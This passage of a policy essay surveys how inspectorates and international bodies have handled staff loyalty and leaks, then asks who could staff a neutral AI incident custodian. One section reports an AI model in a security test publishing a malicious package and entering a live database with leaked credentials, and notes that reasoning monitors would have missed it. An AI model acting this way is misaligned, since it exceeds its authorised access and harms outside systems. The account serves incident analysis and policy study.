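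Syria had a weak legal case for refusing inspectors. In 2013, the Security Council ordered the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons and required Syria to accept the personnel designated by the OPCW or the UN. A Syrian official therefore could not cite the ordinary right to refuse inspectors as confidently as Eslami could.

Like Butler, the OPCW declined to send the team without its expert, but this time the state did not give way. The two sides held no consultations in Syria for more than two years. In 2022 the OPCW offered to continue by letter, which achieved little. In January 2023 it sent a smaller team for limited work, and it later resumed the consultations. Russia argued that the OPCW was holding up the whole process over one person. This was partly right, since several issues on the list did not depend on that expert. But if the OPCW had given way at once, Syria would have learned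 that it could remove whoever asked about the containers.

Syria risked much less by refusing an inspector than Iraq had in 1997. No embargo depended on the team's report, nobody was threatening to bomb Damascus for refusing a visa, and Russia could veto any new measure in the Security Council. The delay also suited the government, which was hiding things. Progress on the main issues began only after rebels overthrew that government in December 2024.

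### Which replies work

The easiest response to a refusal is to send other inspectors. The IAEA did this in 2007, and inspections continued. It had over 160 other inspectors for Iran, and few of the banned ones were specialists. In 2023 it still had well over 100, but it could not easily replace those it had lost, and in December 2024 Iran rejected the substitutes too. Sending substitutes also imposes no penalty on the refusing state. This may have encouraged Iran to refuse inspectors in 2010 and 2023, though it might have refused them anyway.

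Protests have achieved even less. Grossi condemned Iran in public, wrote to Eslami and raised the matter in person, and four governments supported him, but the only result in 14 months was a promise to consider four people. Silence would also have done harm, because other governments use the Agency's reports to decide how far to trust its findings, and they need to know if some of the most qualified inspectors were missing.

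The effect of referring a refusal to a higher body depends on what that body is willing to do. Iran could ignore the IAEA Board's call because it faced no consequences for doing so. The Security Council had more power over Iraq, but its resolution of 12 November 1997 did not by itself bring back any inspectors, and the Americans were gone a day later. The resolution was useful because it showed Iraq that Russia and France would not defend its ban on American inspectors.

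Withdrawing the whole team puts pressure on a state only if the state needs the inspectors' work. Iraq needed UNSCOM's sign-off to sell its oil freely, but Syria could do without anything the OPCW offered. Iran in 2023 was closer to Syria, because it wanted sanctions lifted and the Agency could not offer that. If Grossi had pulled out the remaining inspectors to get the eight back, he would have left more than 120 kilograms of near-weapons-grade uranium unmonitored, and Iran might have been glad to see them go. The Agency might also have struggled to return, as it has since the bombing in June 2025 led its inspectors to leave, though the comparison is imperfect because that departure was not over a staffing dispute.

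An inspectorate can also limit the damage from a refusal in advance by recruiting experts from more countries. If the IAEA's 24 core inspectors had come from 12 countries, two from each, a ban on the French and Germans would have removed four people instead of eight. But experts from more countries are hard to find. Brazil, Japan and the Netherlands have engineers who know centrifuges, but most countries have none. Someone who learns about enrichment only after joining the Agency may have to leave after seven years.

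## How often staff have served their own governments

Iran turned away French and German inspectors because of what their governments had done. Such a ban would be easier to defend if inspectors often served their home states, but nobody knows how many do. An official can serve a government by slanting her findings or by passing on what she learns. Leaks tend to be discovered one at a time, often by luck. Statisticians can sometimes detect slanted decisions, but they need a record of who decided what, and inspectorates do not publish one.

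### Soviet officials at the United Nations

One of the few published estimates of how often staff served their own governments covers the UN Secretariat. In 1985 the US Senate's intelligence committee reported that about 800 Soviet nationals worked for the UN, some 300 of them in New York. American intelligence thought that about a quarter of the Soviets in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. If that share held in New York, about 75 of the Soviets there were intelligence officers.

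The figure came from the Soviet Union's main adversary, but there is stronger evidence that some Soviet staff served their government. In 1978 an American court convicted two Soviet members of the UN staff, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyaev, of espionage for buying naval secrets. In the same year Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet official at the UN, defected. He later wrote that Moscow had expected him to put its interests first, and that he had also been spying for the United States for more than two years. His Soviet nationality would have given a government that feared American spies no reason to refuse him.

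Because Soviet officials depended so heavily on Moscow, their record says little about how a Portuguese chemist on her own contract would behave.

### An inspector who wrote to his own government

Roger Richter was the only American in the IAEA section that covered Iraq. On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Richter had recently accepted a five-year extension of his contract, but he resigned on 16 June and testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee three days later (*The Israeli Air Strike*, 1981). He said that Iraq had organised its programme to make nuclear weapons and that the Agency's inspections could have missed it.

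Richter also disclosed that a year earlier, while still an inspector, he had sent a report on Osirak to the American mission to the IAEA. The State Department admitted that its officials had received and read the report, according to JTA's *Likelihood Emerges State Dept. May Never Report on Review of U.S. Arms*. When Richter offered to read from it, a senator said a State Department official had told him the report was secret. The chairman, Charles Percy, then read aloud the IAEA Statute's article on independence and confidentiality and asked Richter not to continue.

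Both the sender and the recipient confirmed the report, which proves that an inspector informed his home state, but not that the state asked him to. Richter had worked for American nuclear agencies for almost ten years before joining the IAEA, which may explain whom he turned to, but he said he wrote because he felt he was taking part in something misleading.

Gruemm, the Agency's head of safeguards, dismissed Richter's criticism in *Safeguards and Tamuz*, pointing out that the former inspector had never been to Iraq. He argued that making much plutonium at Osirak would have required extra fuel from France and changes to the reactor that any visitor could see. Richter, who had inspected reactors in several other countries, said that Iraq had received only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors since 1976 because states could veto the rest.

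Richter thought these inspectors would hesitate to report anything that might harm their countries' relations with Iraq. He gave no example, so this remains an allegation. According to a reply printed with the hearing, apparently written by an American agency and shown to the IAEA, inspectors were so well motivated and geographically mixed that collusion was extremely unlikely. The reply included no evidence either, and a group drawn from the Soviet Union and Hungary was not very mixed. By November 1981 the IAEA was sending a French and a Soviet inspector together.

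### What a former inspector taught Iraq

In the summer of 1991 a senior Iraqi official admitted to visiting IAEA inspectors that Iraq had secretly used Italian equipment to extract plutonium. The New Yorker's *The Iraqi Bomb* (1993) reports that the official had once been an IAEA inspector, and that he told his former colleagues the experience had made it easier to deceive them. David Kay, an American who led several of the Agency's inspections in Iraq, was at the meeting and said the man "really rubbed their noses in it".

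The story is credible because it has a named witness, but it seems to have only one. Milhollin (1993) repeated it to a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency*, but he had also written the New Yorker article.

Nothing in the story suggests that the official spied while he worked in Vienna. He could have followed every rule there and still gone home knowing how often inspectors came and what they checked. The IAEA counts the knowledge that staff take home as a benefit of rotation, but that knowledge also helps a state that wants to cheat.

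An official's past work can also create a conflict of interest. Maurizio Zifferero, the IAEA's chief inspector for Iraq in 1991, was in charge of finding out what Iraq had done with Italian equipment whose sale he had helped to negotiate in the 1970s, when he worked for Italy's atomic energy commission. Other inspectors accused him of being careless with secrets, which he denied, and nobody showed that he was serving Italy.

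### Lent monitors in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, kept unarmed monitors in Ukraine from 2014 to 2022. Governments lent most of the monitors, who watched ceasefire lines and reported on weapons and shelling.

In 2015 a Ukrainian television channel broadcast footage of a Russian monitor, Maxim Udovichenko, apparently drunk, describing his military past. RFE/RL reported that he called himself a retired lieutenant colonel of special forces who had left the army in 2010. Interfax-Ukraine quoted him as saying he was a Russian military intelligence officer. He also said it had been easy to join the mission.

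The Russian monitor's background is credible because he described it himself, but the two accounts leave it unclear whether he was still serving. Neither shows that he sent Moscow any information. His military past did not disqualify him, because the mission needed some monitors with such experience, its deputy head, Alexander Hug, said in UNIAN's *OSCE misbehaving Russian observer dismissed from Ukraine mission*. Hug added that member states were responsible for finding qualified people. In Kyiv Post's *OSCE's impartiality questioned as monitor turns out to be ex-Russian intelligence officer*, an OSCE press officer admitted that the organisation relied on the good will of the states that lent it staff.

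The mission had 32 Russians in eastern Ukraine at the time, so Udovichenko was about 3 per cent of them. That is a poor estimate of the share who had intelligence backgrounds, because the mission dismissed him for being drunk, and a sober officer who avoided cameras would probably have kept his post.

A more serious report came in July 2018, when the German broadcaster ARD said that Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, had obtained internal documents from a spy who was probably on the mission's staff, according to RFE/RL's *OSCE's Ukraine Observer Mission 'Concerned' About Reported Russian Spy Leak*. The documents included personal files on hundreds of staff. AFP's *OSCE Ukraine mission says claim of Russian spying 'big blow'* (2018) adds that the files described the kinds of women that monitors liked. This would have been useful to anyone trying to recruit or blackmail a monitor,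 so one leak could have led to others. The mission took the report seriously and promised to investigate. ARD did not identify the spy, so the spy's nationality is unknown.

Russia has also made accusations. The FSB detained Artem Shestakov, a Ukrainian interpreter for the mission, and said he had confessed to passing Ukraine the locations of military units (RFE/RL), but a confession made in a security service's custody is weak evidence. In 2022 a court run by Russian-backed separatists in Luhansk sentenced two of the mission's Ukrainian employees to 13 years in prison for treason. The OSCE said they had only been doing their jobs. Ukrinform's *Ukraine counterintelligence thwarts Russian plot to discredit OSCE* reports that Ukraine's security service has since accused the FSB of planning staged news reports about OSCE spies, though this claim also comes from one side in the war.

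### Iran's accusations and the Agency's stolen documents

Iran's claims about the IAEA became much harsher after the attacks of June 2025. In July, Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that guards kept finding microchips in inspectors' shoes and that the inspectors were spies, according to Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025). Later that month the newspaper Kayhan, which is close to Iran's Supreme Leader, called the Agency the eyes of America and Israel and cited hidden spying devices (Iran International). Kayhan seems to have been repeating the same allegation, and Iran does not appear to have shown a chip publicly or named an inspector.

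The IAEA can answer an accusation more easily when it concerns a particular person. In 2019 Iran said that an inspector had set off an explosives alarm at its Natanz enrichment plant, and briefly stopped her from leaving the country. The IAEA replied that it disagreed with Iran's account and that detaining her was unacceptable.

Iranian media also claimed in June 2025 that captured Israeli files showed the Agency giving Israel the names of scientists whom Israel later killed. Iran's intelligence minister later said his service had obtained a large collection of Israeli files. Israel could have learned at least some of the names elsewhere, because the UN Security Council had put two of the best-known scientists on a public sanctions list in 2007. The headline of Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* describes a different accusation, since Israel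 could have monitored the Agency without help from Agency staff.

The Agency has made a better-supported accusation of its own, telling member states on 31 May 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential Agency documents. Grossi called this bad and contrary to the spirit of cooperation, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask on coming visits. An operator who knows the questions can prepare answers and clean up the site before inspectors arrive.

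Grossi said in Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) that the incident was several years old. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2022 that Iranian officials circulated internal IAEA papers between 2004 and 2006. Nobody has publicly explained how Iran got them. A member of staff may have copied them, but a hacker or a government friendly to Iran could also have supplied them, so a leak is poor evidence that an employee was disloyal. In April 2018, for example, the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers it had caught trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a parked car.

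### The Douma disclosures

Two OPCW inspectors wrote internal papers that they or others later leaked, apparently for reasons unrelated to the inspectors' home states. In April 2018 an attack on Douma, a town near Damascus, killed 43 people. An OPCW fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two months later a group of British academics published an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, a South African inspector. In November WikiLeaks published an email of protest from Brendan Whelan, an Irish chemist who had worked on the mission.

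Henderson examined the two gas cylinders found at apartment buildings in Douma. He thought they had more likely been placed there by hand than fallen from an aircraft, which would mean the scene was staged. Whelan objected that managers had rewritten a draft report in June 2018 and made the evidence for chlorine look firmer than it was. He argued that the samples contained only traces of chlorinated compounds and that toxicologists the team consulted had doubted that chlorine caused the victims' symptoms.

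The OPCW's inquiry found in February 2020 that Henderson and Whelan had both broken their duty of confidentiality. It said Henderson had helped the fact-finding mission from outside and had not seen the witness interviews or laboratory results, and that most of the work was done after Whelan left the organisation. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said the two men were not whistle-blowers and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

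The dissenters replied that Henderson had inspected the cylinders in Douma himself, and that the inquiry had covered who broke the rules but not the scientific objections. Bustani, the OPCW's former Director-General, supported them. Their criticism of the inquiry was fair, since its subject was the breach of confidentiality.

They were probably wrong about the attack itself. A second OPCW team considered whether it had been staged, rejected that explanation, and concluded in January 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had very likely dropped both cylinders. After the Syrian government fell, medical workers who had denied in 2018 that there was a chemical attack told journalists that officials had forced them to deny it.

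Syria and Russia gained from the disclosures, and Russia arranged for Henderson to address an informal meeting of the UN Security Council by video. But there is no good evidence that either man worked for any government. Screening staff by nationality would hardly have flagged a South African and an Irishman, and a rule against secondment would not have applied to two people the OPCW had hired directly.

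### Judges, commissioners and skating officials

Researchers have studied national loyalty more systematically in courts and lending bodies than in verification bodies. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005) that the Court's judges voted for their own states about 90 per cent of the time. Unbiased judges would do so about half the time if their states had no better cases than the opposing states. When their own states were not involved, judges tended to favour countries similar to their own in wealth and political system.

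Some of these judges were close to being lent staff, because a state without a judge of its own nationality on the court may choose one for its case. The judges' votes are also public, so a government can see how its national voted and reward or punish her for it. But it usually cannot tell from an inspection report which inspector wrote which sentence.

The evidence from the European Court of Human Rights is more encouraging. Erik Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) used judges' dissents to estimate their leanings and found no sign that they ruled against states out of geopolitical rivalry. It did find some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments. Judges then served six-year terms that states could renew, but since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term. Judges from former communist countries were more likely than others to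 rule against their own governments, so nationality did predict votes there, but in the opposite direction from what most people would fear.

Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider, in *Towards the Greater Good?* (2018), measured favouritism by comparing European Union countries' shares of the budget before, during and after one of their nationals was Commissioner for Agriculture, who controlled the largest fund. Providing the commissioner raised a country's share of the whole budget by about one percentage point, or about €850 million a year. Commissioners, like inspectors, promise to take no instructions from governments, but their home governments nominate them and many return to national politics. They also have far more discretion than an inspector who weighs uranium.

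For comparison, Ashwin Kaja and Eric Werker found in 2010 that developing countries with a seat on the World Bank's board received roughly twice as much from its main lending arm as those without one. Board directors represent governments, so the study measures the benefit of having a representative, not bias by officials who are supposed to be neutral.

None of these studies separates the effect of nationality from the effect of who controls an official's career. A 2006 study of sports judges by the economist Eric Zitzewitz comes closer. It compared figure skating and ski jumping, where judges in both sports gave higher marks to athletes from their own countries. National federations chose the skating judges, and more biased judges were more likely to get Olympic assignments, whereas the international federation chose the ski-jumping judges, and bias hurt their prospects. Ski-jumping judges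 also offset a colleague's favouritism in their own marks, while skating judges seemed to trade votes.

The result fits Hammarskjöld's warning about an official's next job. It suggests that a body can reduce bias without excluding any nationality if it chooses its own staff and promotes the fair ones. However, judging skating is very different from inspecting centrifuges, and the two sports differ in other respects.

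### Surveys of officials on loan

The European Commission, the EU's executive, borrows officials from member governments. Jarle Trondal, Caspar van den Berg and Semin Suvarierol surveyed and interviewed current and former seconded officials for *The Compound Machinery of Government* (2008). The officials felt attached mainly to their department in the Commission, their profession and the Commission as a whole, and much less to the governments that had lent them. Their attachment to the Commission largely disappeared after they went home.

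That is better than Hammarskjöld might have expected, probably because officials on loan to the Commission spend their days with its staff working on its files, and the ministries that sent them may barely keep in touch. But the surveys rely on self-reports, and someone secretly working for a ministry would presumably not mention it. The experts also came from friendly states and mostly handled matters such as farming or transport rules, which few of their governments would have risked a scandal to learn about.

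Permanent staff also arrive with existing views. Liesbet Hooghe surveyed senior Commission officials in 1996 and 2002 and found strong support for European cooperation, but she traced it more to their experiences in their own countries than to their years in the Commission. If the same is true of inspectorates, the independence of their staff depends more on who is recruited than on how long their contracts last.

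These studies all concern judgement or attitude. An official could record every measurement correctly and still copy the file for her government. No published study seems to have measured how often that happens.

### Controls against insiders

Verification bodies therefore try to limit how much harm a disloyal person could do, most commonly by giving people only the information they need for their work. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to handle confidential information this way, and OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave.

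Around 1988 the German magazine Der Spiegel obtained a classified IAEA report on safeguards and took it as evidence that states were diverting nuclear material. In *Interview with David Kay* (Kay and Sutterlin, 2000), Kay says that classified papers in the UN system were about as secure as if a newspaper had printed them. The Director General asked him to rewrite the report so that everyone could read it, which took about six months. This was sensible, because staff cannot leak what the organisation has already published.

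Restricting information also causes mistakes. If the OPCW's account is right, Henderson reached his conclusion without seeing evidence that his colleagues had. The New Yorker reported that the IAEA withheld so much information in Iraq that UNSCOM's inspectors complained they did not know what to ask for.

Mixing nationalities in a team can discourage bias, but it also spreads knowledge. The New Yorker noted that inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons could learn in Iraq which machines a bomb programme needs, where to buy them and how to avoid detection. There is some evidence from ski jumping judges that colleagues correct each other's bias, but little that they notice leaks.

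Splitting a task between people who cannot easily collude works well for physical evidence. When the OPCW sends samples away for analysis, at least two laboratories must test them. The IAEA labels its environmental samples with code numbers so that technicians do not know which country a swab came from. A technician who wanted to protect her home state would have to guess which sample to spoil, and a second laboratory could still get a different result. These measures protect the test results, but one person can still quickly photograph the inspectors' notes.

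Computer logs can show who opened a file, but the IAEA and the OPCW do not publish how many insiders their systems have caught, so the best evidence comes from elsewhere. In 2022, John Jiang, Nick Culbertson and Ge Bai reported on a hospital whose software flagged 444 employees for looking at patients' records without permission. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them, and four (2 per cent) did it again. Of the 225 who received no warning, 90 (40 per cent) did it again.

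Most of the hospital employees were probably just curious, and a trained spy would be harder to discourage. A log is also less useful against someone who has a good reason to open the file. Richter's work covered Iraq, so a record of him reading about Osirak would have looked normal.

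## Who could staff a neutral AI custodian

An AI custodian would face the same risk from insiders and would have to recruit from a much smaller group than a hospital or even a nuclear inspectorate. When a state or company reported that one of its AI systems had done something dangerous, the custodian's staff would judge how serious the incident was and whether anyone else needed to act. They would then have to warn the other states and companies without revealing how capable the model was or how to repeat what it had done.

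No neutral AI custodian exists. California and the European Union already require developers to report serious incidents to state and EU authorities, but a Chinese company has little reason to trust those authorities with its secrets.

### One incident as a custodian would see it

In the summer of 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It described the worst in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had asked Claude Mythos 5 to hack a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left it connected. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that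 scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Anthropic first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation, but it changed its view in September. Its researchers had shown each piece of evidence separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then mentioned that the internet might be real in 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but went ahead with the plan about as often as before. It reliably abandoned the plan only when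 a message stated outright that the target was live. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its conduct reckless, but found no attempt to hide anything.

A custodian that had received only the July account would have had a misleading report from a company apparently acting in good faith. To get a more accurate one, it would have needed staff who knew which experiments to ask for.

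The warning could have been short. All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a supplier Anthropic named in its first report, so the custodian could have told other developers to check whether their security tests could reach the internet. It would have had to leave out how the model got out of the test. It would also have had to conceal that one of the four models was an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5, since rivals would like to know what Anthropic had in reserve.

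Leaving the company's name out of a warning would not always hide its identity. If only three companies reported to the custodian, each would know that a warning about another company's incident concerned one of the other two, and a single detail about the test might reveal which one.

### The skills needed

Anthropic's investigation gives a fair idea of whom the custodian would have to hire:

- A security engineer, to work out from the logs which outside systems the model reached and what harm it did.
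- Someone who builds tests for AI models, to find out why this one was connected and whether other tests have the same fault.
- An alignment researcher, who studies whether models behave as people intend, to read the model's written reasoning and rerun it from edited records.
- An interpretability researcher, to look inside the model for signs that it knew more than it wrote. Anthropic used two such tools and warned that one of them can make things up.
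- A data engineer, to search the records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 and missed the fourth incident. The next covered about 481 million.
- An editor who understands both security and trade secrets, to write the warning.

One person might fill two of these roles, but the custodian would need at least two people for each so that it could keep someone off a case about her former employer. That makes about a dozen specialists, not counting cover for leave.

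AI models could do some of this work, as Claude did when it reviewed 9.2 million records that the second search had flagged. But the custodian would have to be careful. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

Skilled staff would also need access to the model to rerun it, and to its internal workings to use interpretability tools. The company keeps those workings private. Anthropic has agreed to give something close to this access to METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. METR's investigators can see a wide range of records and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks.

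### Where these people work

Most published figures on AI talent count people who write conference papers, a far larger group than those who could investigate Mythos 5. These figures also undercount researchers at the largest companies, which publish less than they used to. They are still a reasonable guide to which countries AI researchers work in. The Paulson Institute's Global AI Talent Tracker estimated that in 2022 American institutions employed 42 per cent of top-tier AI researchers and Chinese institutions 28 per cent.

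Many AI researchers in the United States come from China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) tracked 100 leading researchers who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Younger researchers may choose differently. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* quotes a doctoral student in Texas who thought that about 30 per cent of their peers went back, and mentions Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent. China also trains more of the next generation. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nine of the ten most common undergraduate universities among researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2025.

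The experts are even more concentrated by employer. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the network of people across the leading AI organisations as small and dense, and traces the intellectual origins of nearly every important model through OpenAI, which had recruited heavily from Google Brain. If a custodian hired from five companies, many of its staff might therefore be former colleagues.

Recruiting from consultancies would not end the shortage. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) examined 403 firms and estimated that about 1,100 of their roughly 3.3 million employees do machine-learning research, with a plausible range from about 250 to 3,200. That is roughly one in 2,900, and few of these researchers have probably worked on a frontier model. The shortage resembles that of weapons experts for the Iraq inspections, except that most AI experts work for companies rather than governments.

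### What they earn

Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated from Anthropic's filings that its staff cost an average of $106,920 each per month in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $1.3 million a year, averaged over everyone from researchers to recruiters. Share awards made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion total, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. The rest, which covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to about $450,000 per person a year.

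A senior specialist at the UN takes home very roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year, depending on the city, and usually pays no national income tax on it. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. In 2024, the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models, recruited technology specialists in a staff group whose basic pay starts at around €50,000 before allowances. No adjustment for the difference between an employer's costs and take-home pay would close a gap this large.

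A custodian could pay more than the UN does. A dozen specialists at Anthropic's average cost would come to about $15 million a year. Governments could easily afford that, but they might find it harder to explain why an AI investigator earned several times as much as the UN Secretary-General.

The shares matter more than the salaries. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in equity, or some $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. Most hold less than that average, because at least 400 early staff hold $100 million or more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) adds that the total is the gross value of options and restricted shares, so it does not subtract what holders must pay to turn options into shares. Even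 so, a researcher who could take home $5 million by staying another year would need an unusual sense of duty to leave for the UN.

The same wealth might help recruitment later. People who have already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to work for a UN salary, and some may want to.

### An employer as a second loyalty

UN rules on independence treat an official's government as the main threat. A custodian's staff could also favor a company, even one based in a country where they had never lived.

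Suppose an Anthropic researcher with the average holding joins the custodian. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares on the first trading day and another 35 per cent after the company reports its earnings for 2026. If she sold all she could, she would still have 55 per cent, worth about $24 million at the offer price. A custodian's finding that made the shares fall by a tenth would cost her $2.4 million, or 13 years' pay at $180,000 a year. A rival company would worry that she might gain if its own incident looked worse than Anthropic's.

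Selling everything would remove this conflict. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies building the most capable models when he became the first chair of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. The Anthropic researcher could not sell her shares until the restrictions on them ended. The custodian would have to wait for her or keep her off every case in which the share price might matter, which could be most of them.

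Staff on loan from a company would have a further tie to it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares that lets employees vote on limited matters. An Anthropic employee lent to the custodian might keep a small vote in one of the companies she was supposed to assess.

Confidentiality agreements bind people after they leave. If the researcher reads a report from OpenAI and recognises a fault she once saw at Anthropic, she may not be free to tell her new colleagues, even though that knowledge is what made her worth hiring. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers also threatened former staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public.

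The rules on non-compete terms, which stop people from joining a rival for a time, depend on where a person works. California does not enforce them against ordinary employees. British courts may enforce reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used terms of up to a year in London. Chinese law allows terms of up to two years. A custodian is hardly a competitor in the usual sense, but a company could still argue that the custodian employs the company's rivals. The custodian could probably hire fastest from San Francisco, which would add to its American bias.

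The researcher may also want to return to her previous work. A three-year contract with the custodian would take her out of a field that changes every few months, and the companies whose reports she had read would value her most afterwards. Like the former IAEA inspector who helped Iraq hide its nuclear programme, she could help them with what she remembered, without copying any documents.

Ties to AI companies are in one respect easier to manage than nationality, because people can sell shares and a company can release someone from a contract. But many experts have worked for two or three rival companies, so each may have several former employers to declare, whereas an IAEA inspector usually has one home state.

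### Export controls and security clearances

A government could also prevent the custodian's staff from examining a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person used its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block foreigners alone at short notice, so it turned off the models for everyone.

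Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some "trusted partners", but only for Mythos 5. It ended the whole order on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records. The legal basis was new and doubtful. According to Mayer Brown, the department had held in three earlier opinions that remote use of software was not an export, and a customer with employees in Canada went to court over the order. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, so outsiders had to rely partly on Anthropic's description of it.

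During those weeks, a Portuguese member of the custodian's staff could probably have read a report about Mythos 5 but could not have rerun the model to check it, while an American colleague could have been allowed to. The order would therefore have had much the same effect as refusing every foreign inspector, but with no list of names, no time limit and no board to hear complaints.

Security clearances raise a similar problem. The United States rarely grants them to anyone but its own citizens, and a British clearance usually requires some years of residence. If an incident involved a military system or a weakness in a power grid, the file might well include secret material, and each state could then decide who saw its part. A state could also withdraw a clearance from one of its nationals whose findings it disliked. Licences and clearances could therefore give governments the veto over hiring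 that the UN's founders refused them.

China can control its experts more directly. The Information reported in March 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had taken the passports of some of its staff. If that became common, a custodian in Geneva could recruit leading Chinese experts only with Beijing's permission. Chinese experts already in the United States would be easier to recruit, but both governments might suspect them.

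### How existing AI bodies choose people

Many AI experts want to advise the UN. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said that its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, or more than 65 for each place, and would serve for three years in a personal capacity. But the members can keep their jobs, and they assess research rather than companies' secrets, so the number of candidates is weak evidence of how many experts would join a custodian full time.

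The panel's founding resolution lets no more than two members share a nationality or an affiliation. IISD lists two members each from Germany and the United States, and one each from Russia, Iran and Israel. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine still saw a potential conflict of interest in an expert nominated by Russia. The United States voted against the appointments despite the two American members.

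A limit of two people per company would let five companies hold a quarter of the places on a panel of 40, but 10 of the 12 places on a custodian's team. A limit that also counted former employers would be more useful, but it might exclude many of the people who know frontier models best.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report in the summer of 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised it for naming its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and for including no declarations of its members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel collects them in confidence and has a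 committee review them. Part of the problem began with the resolution. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and left open how the panel would set its rules of procedure.

Public declarations suit a panel whose work is public, but for a custodian they might reveal too much. If it published which investigators had stepped aside from which cases, rivals could infer which company each incident involved. The climate panel's confidential method would be safer, provided that the companies could trust the committee.

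The *International AI Safety Report* (second edition, February 2026) regularly reviews research on AI risks and separates its writers from the governments that support it. About 100 experts contribute, advised by nominees of some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. AI companies comment on drafts but do not decide what goes in. The secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, so this international project still depends on one government for its office staff.

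The UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a public body can hire people with a custodian's skills. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. Its staff also find incidents themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that on 4 August the institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet, to which the testers had deliberately connected the model. The British government can delay or restrict the jobs officials take after they leave, for up to two years if they held senior posts. But the institute's staff work for that government, so a Chinese company would have no more reason to send them its secrets than an American company would have to send its secrets to the Chinese government.

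The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025 and could begin fining developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act in August 2026. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. For two years after leaving, they must tell the Commission about new jobs, and it can forbid some of them. Contract staff must normally be EU citizens, which rules out most American and Chinese experts.

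The AI Act also provides for a panel of outside scientists, which can alert the Office to serious risks from a model. This power resembles the custodian's duty to warn. The panel has the strictest rules on company ties of any of these bodies. Members must be independent of every AI provider and must publish their interests. Such a panel will have fewer conflicts of interest than one full of people who recently worked at AI laboratories, but it will probably know less about how the companies build and test their newest models.

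### People who have left the companies

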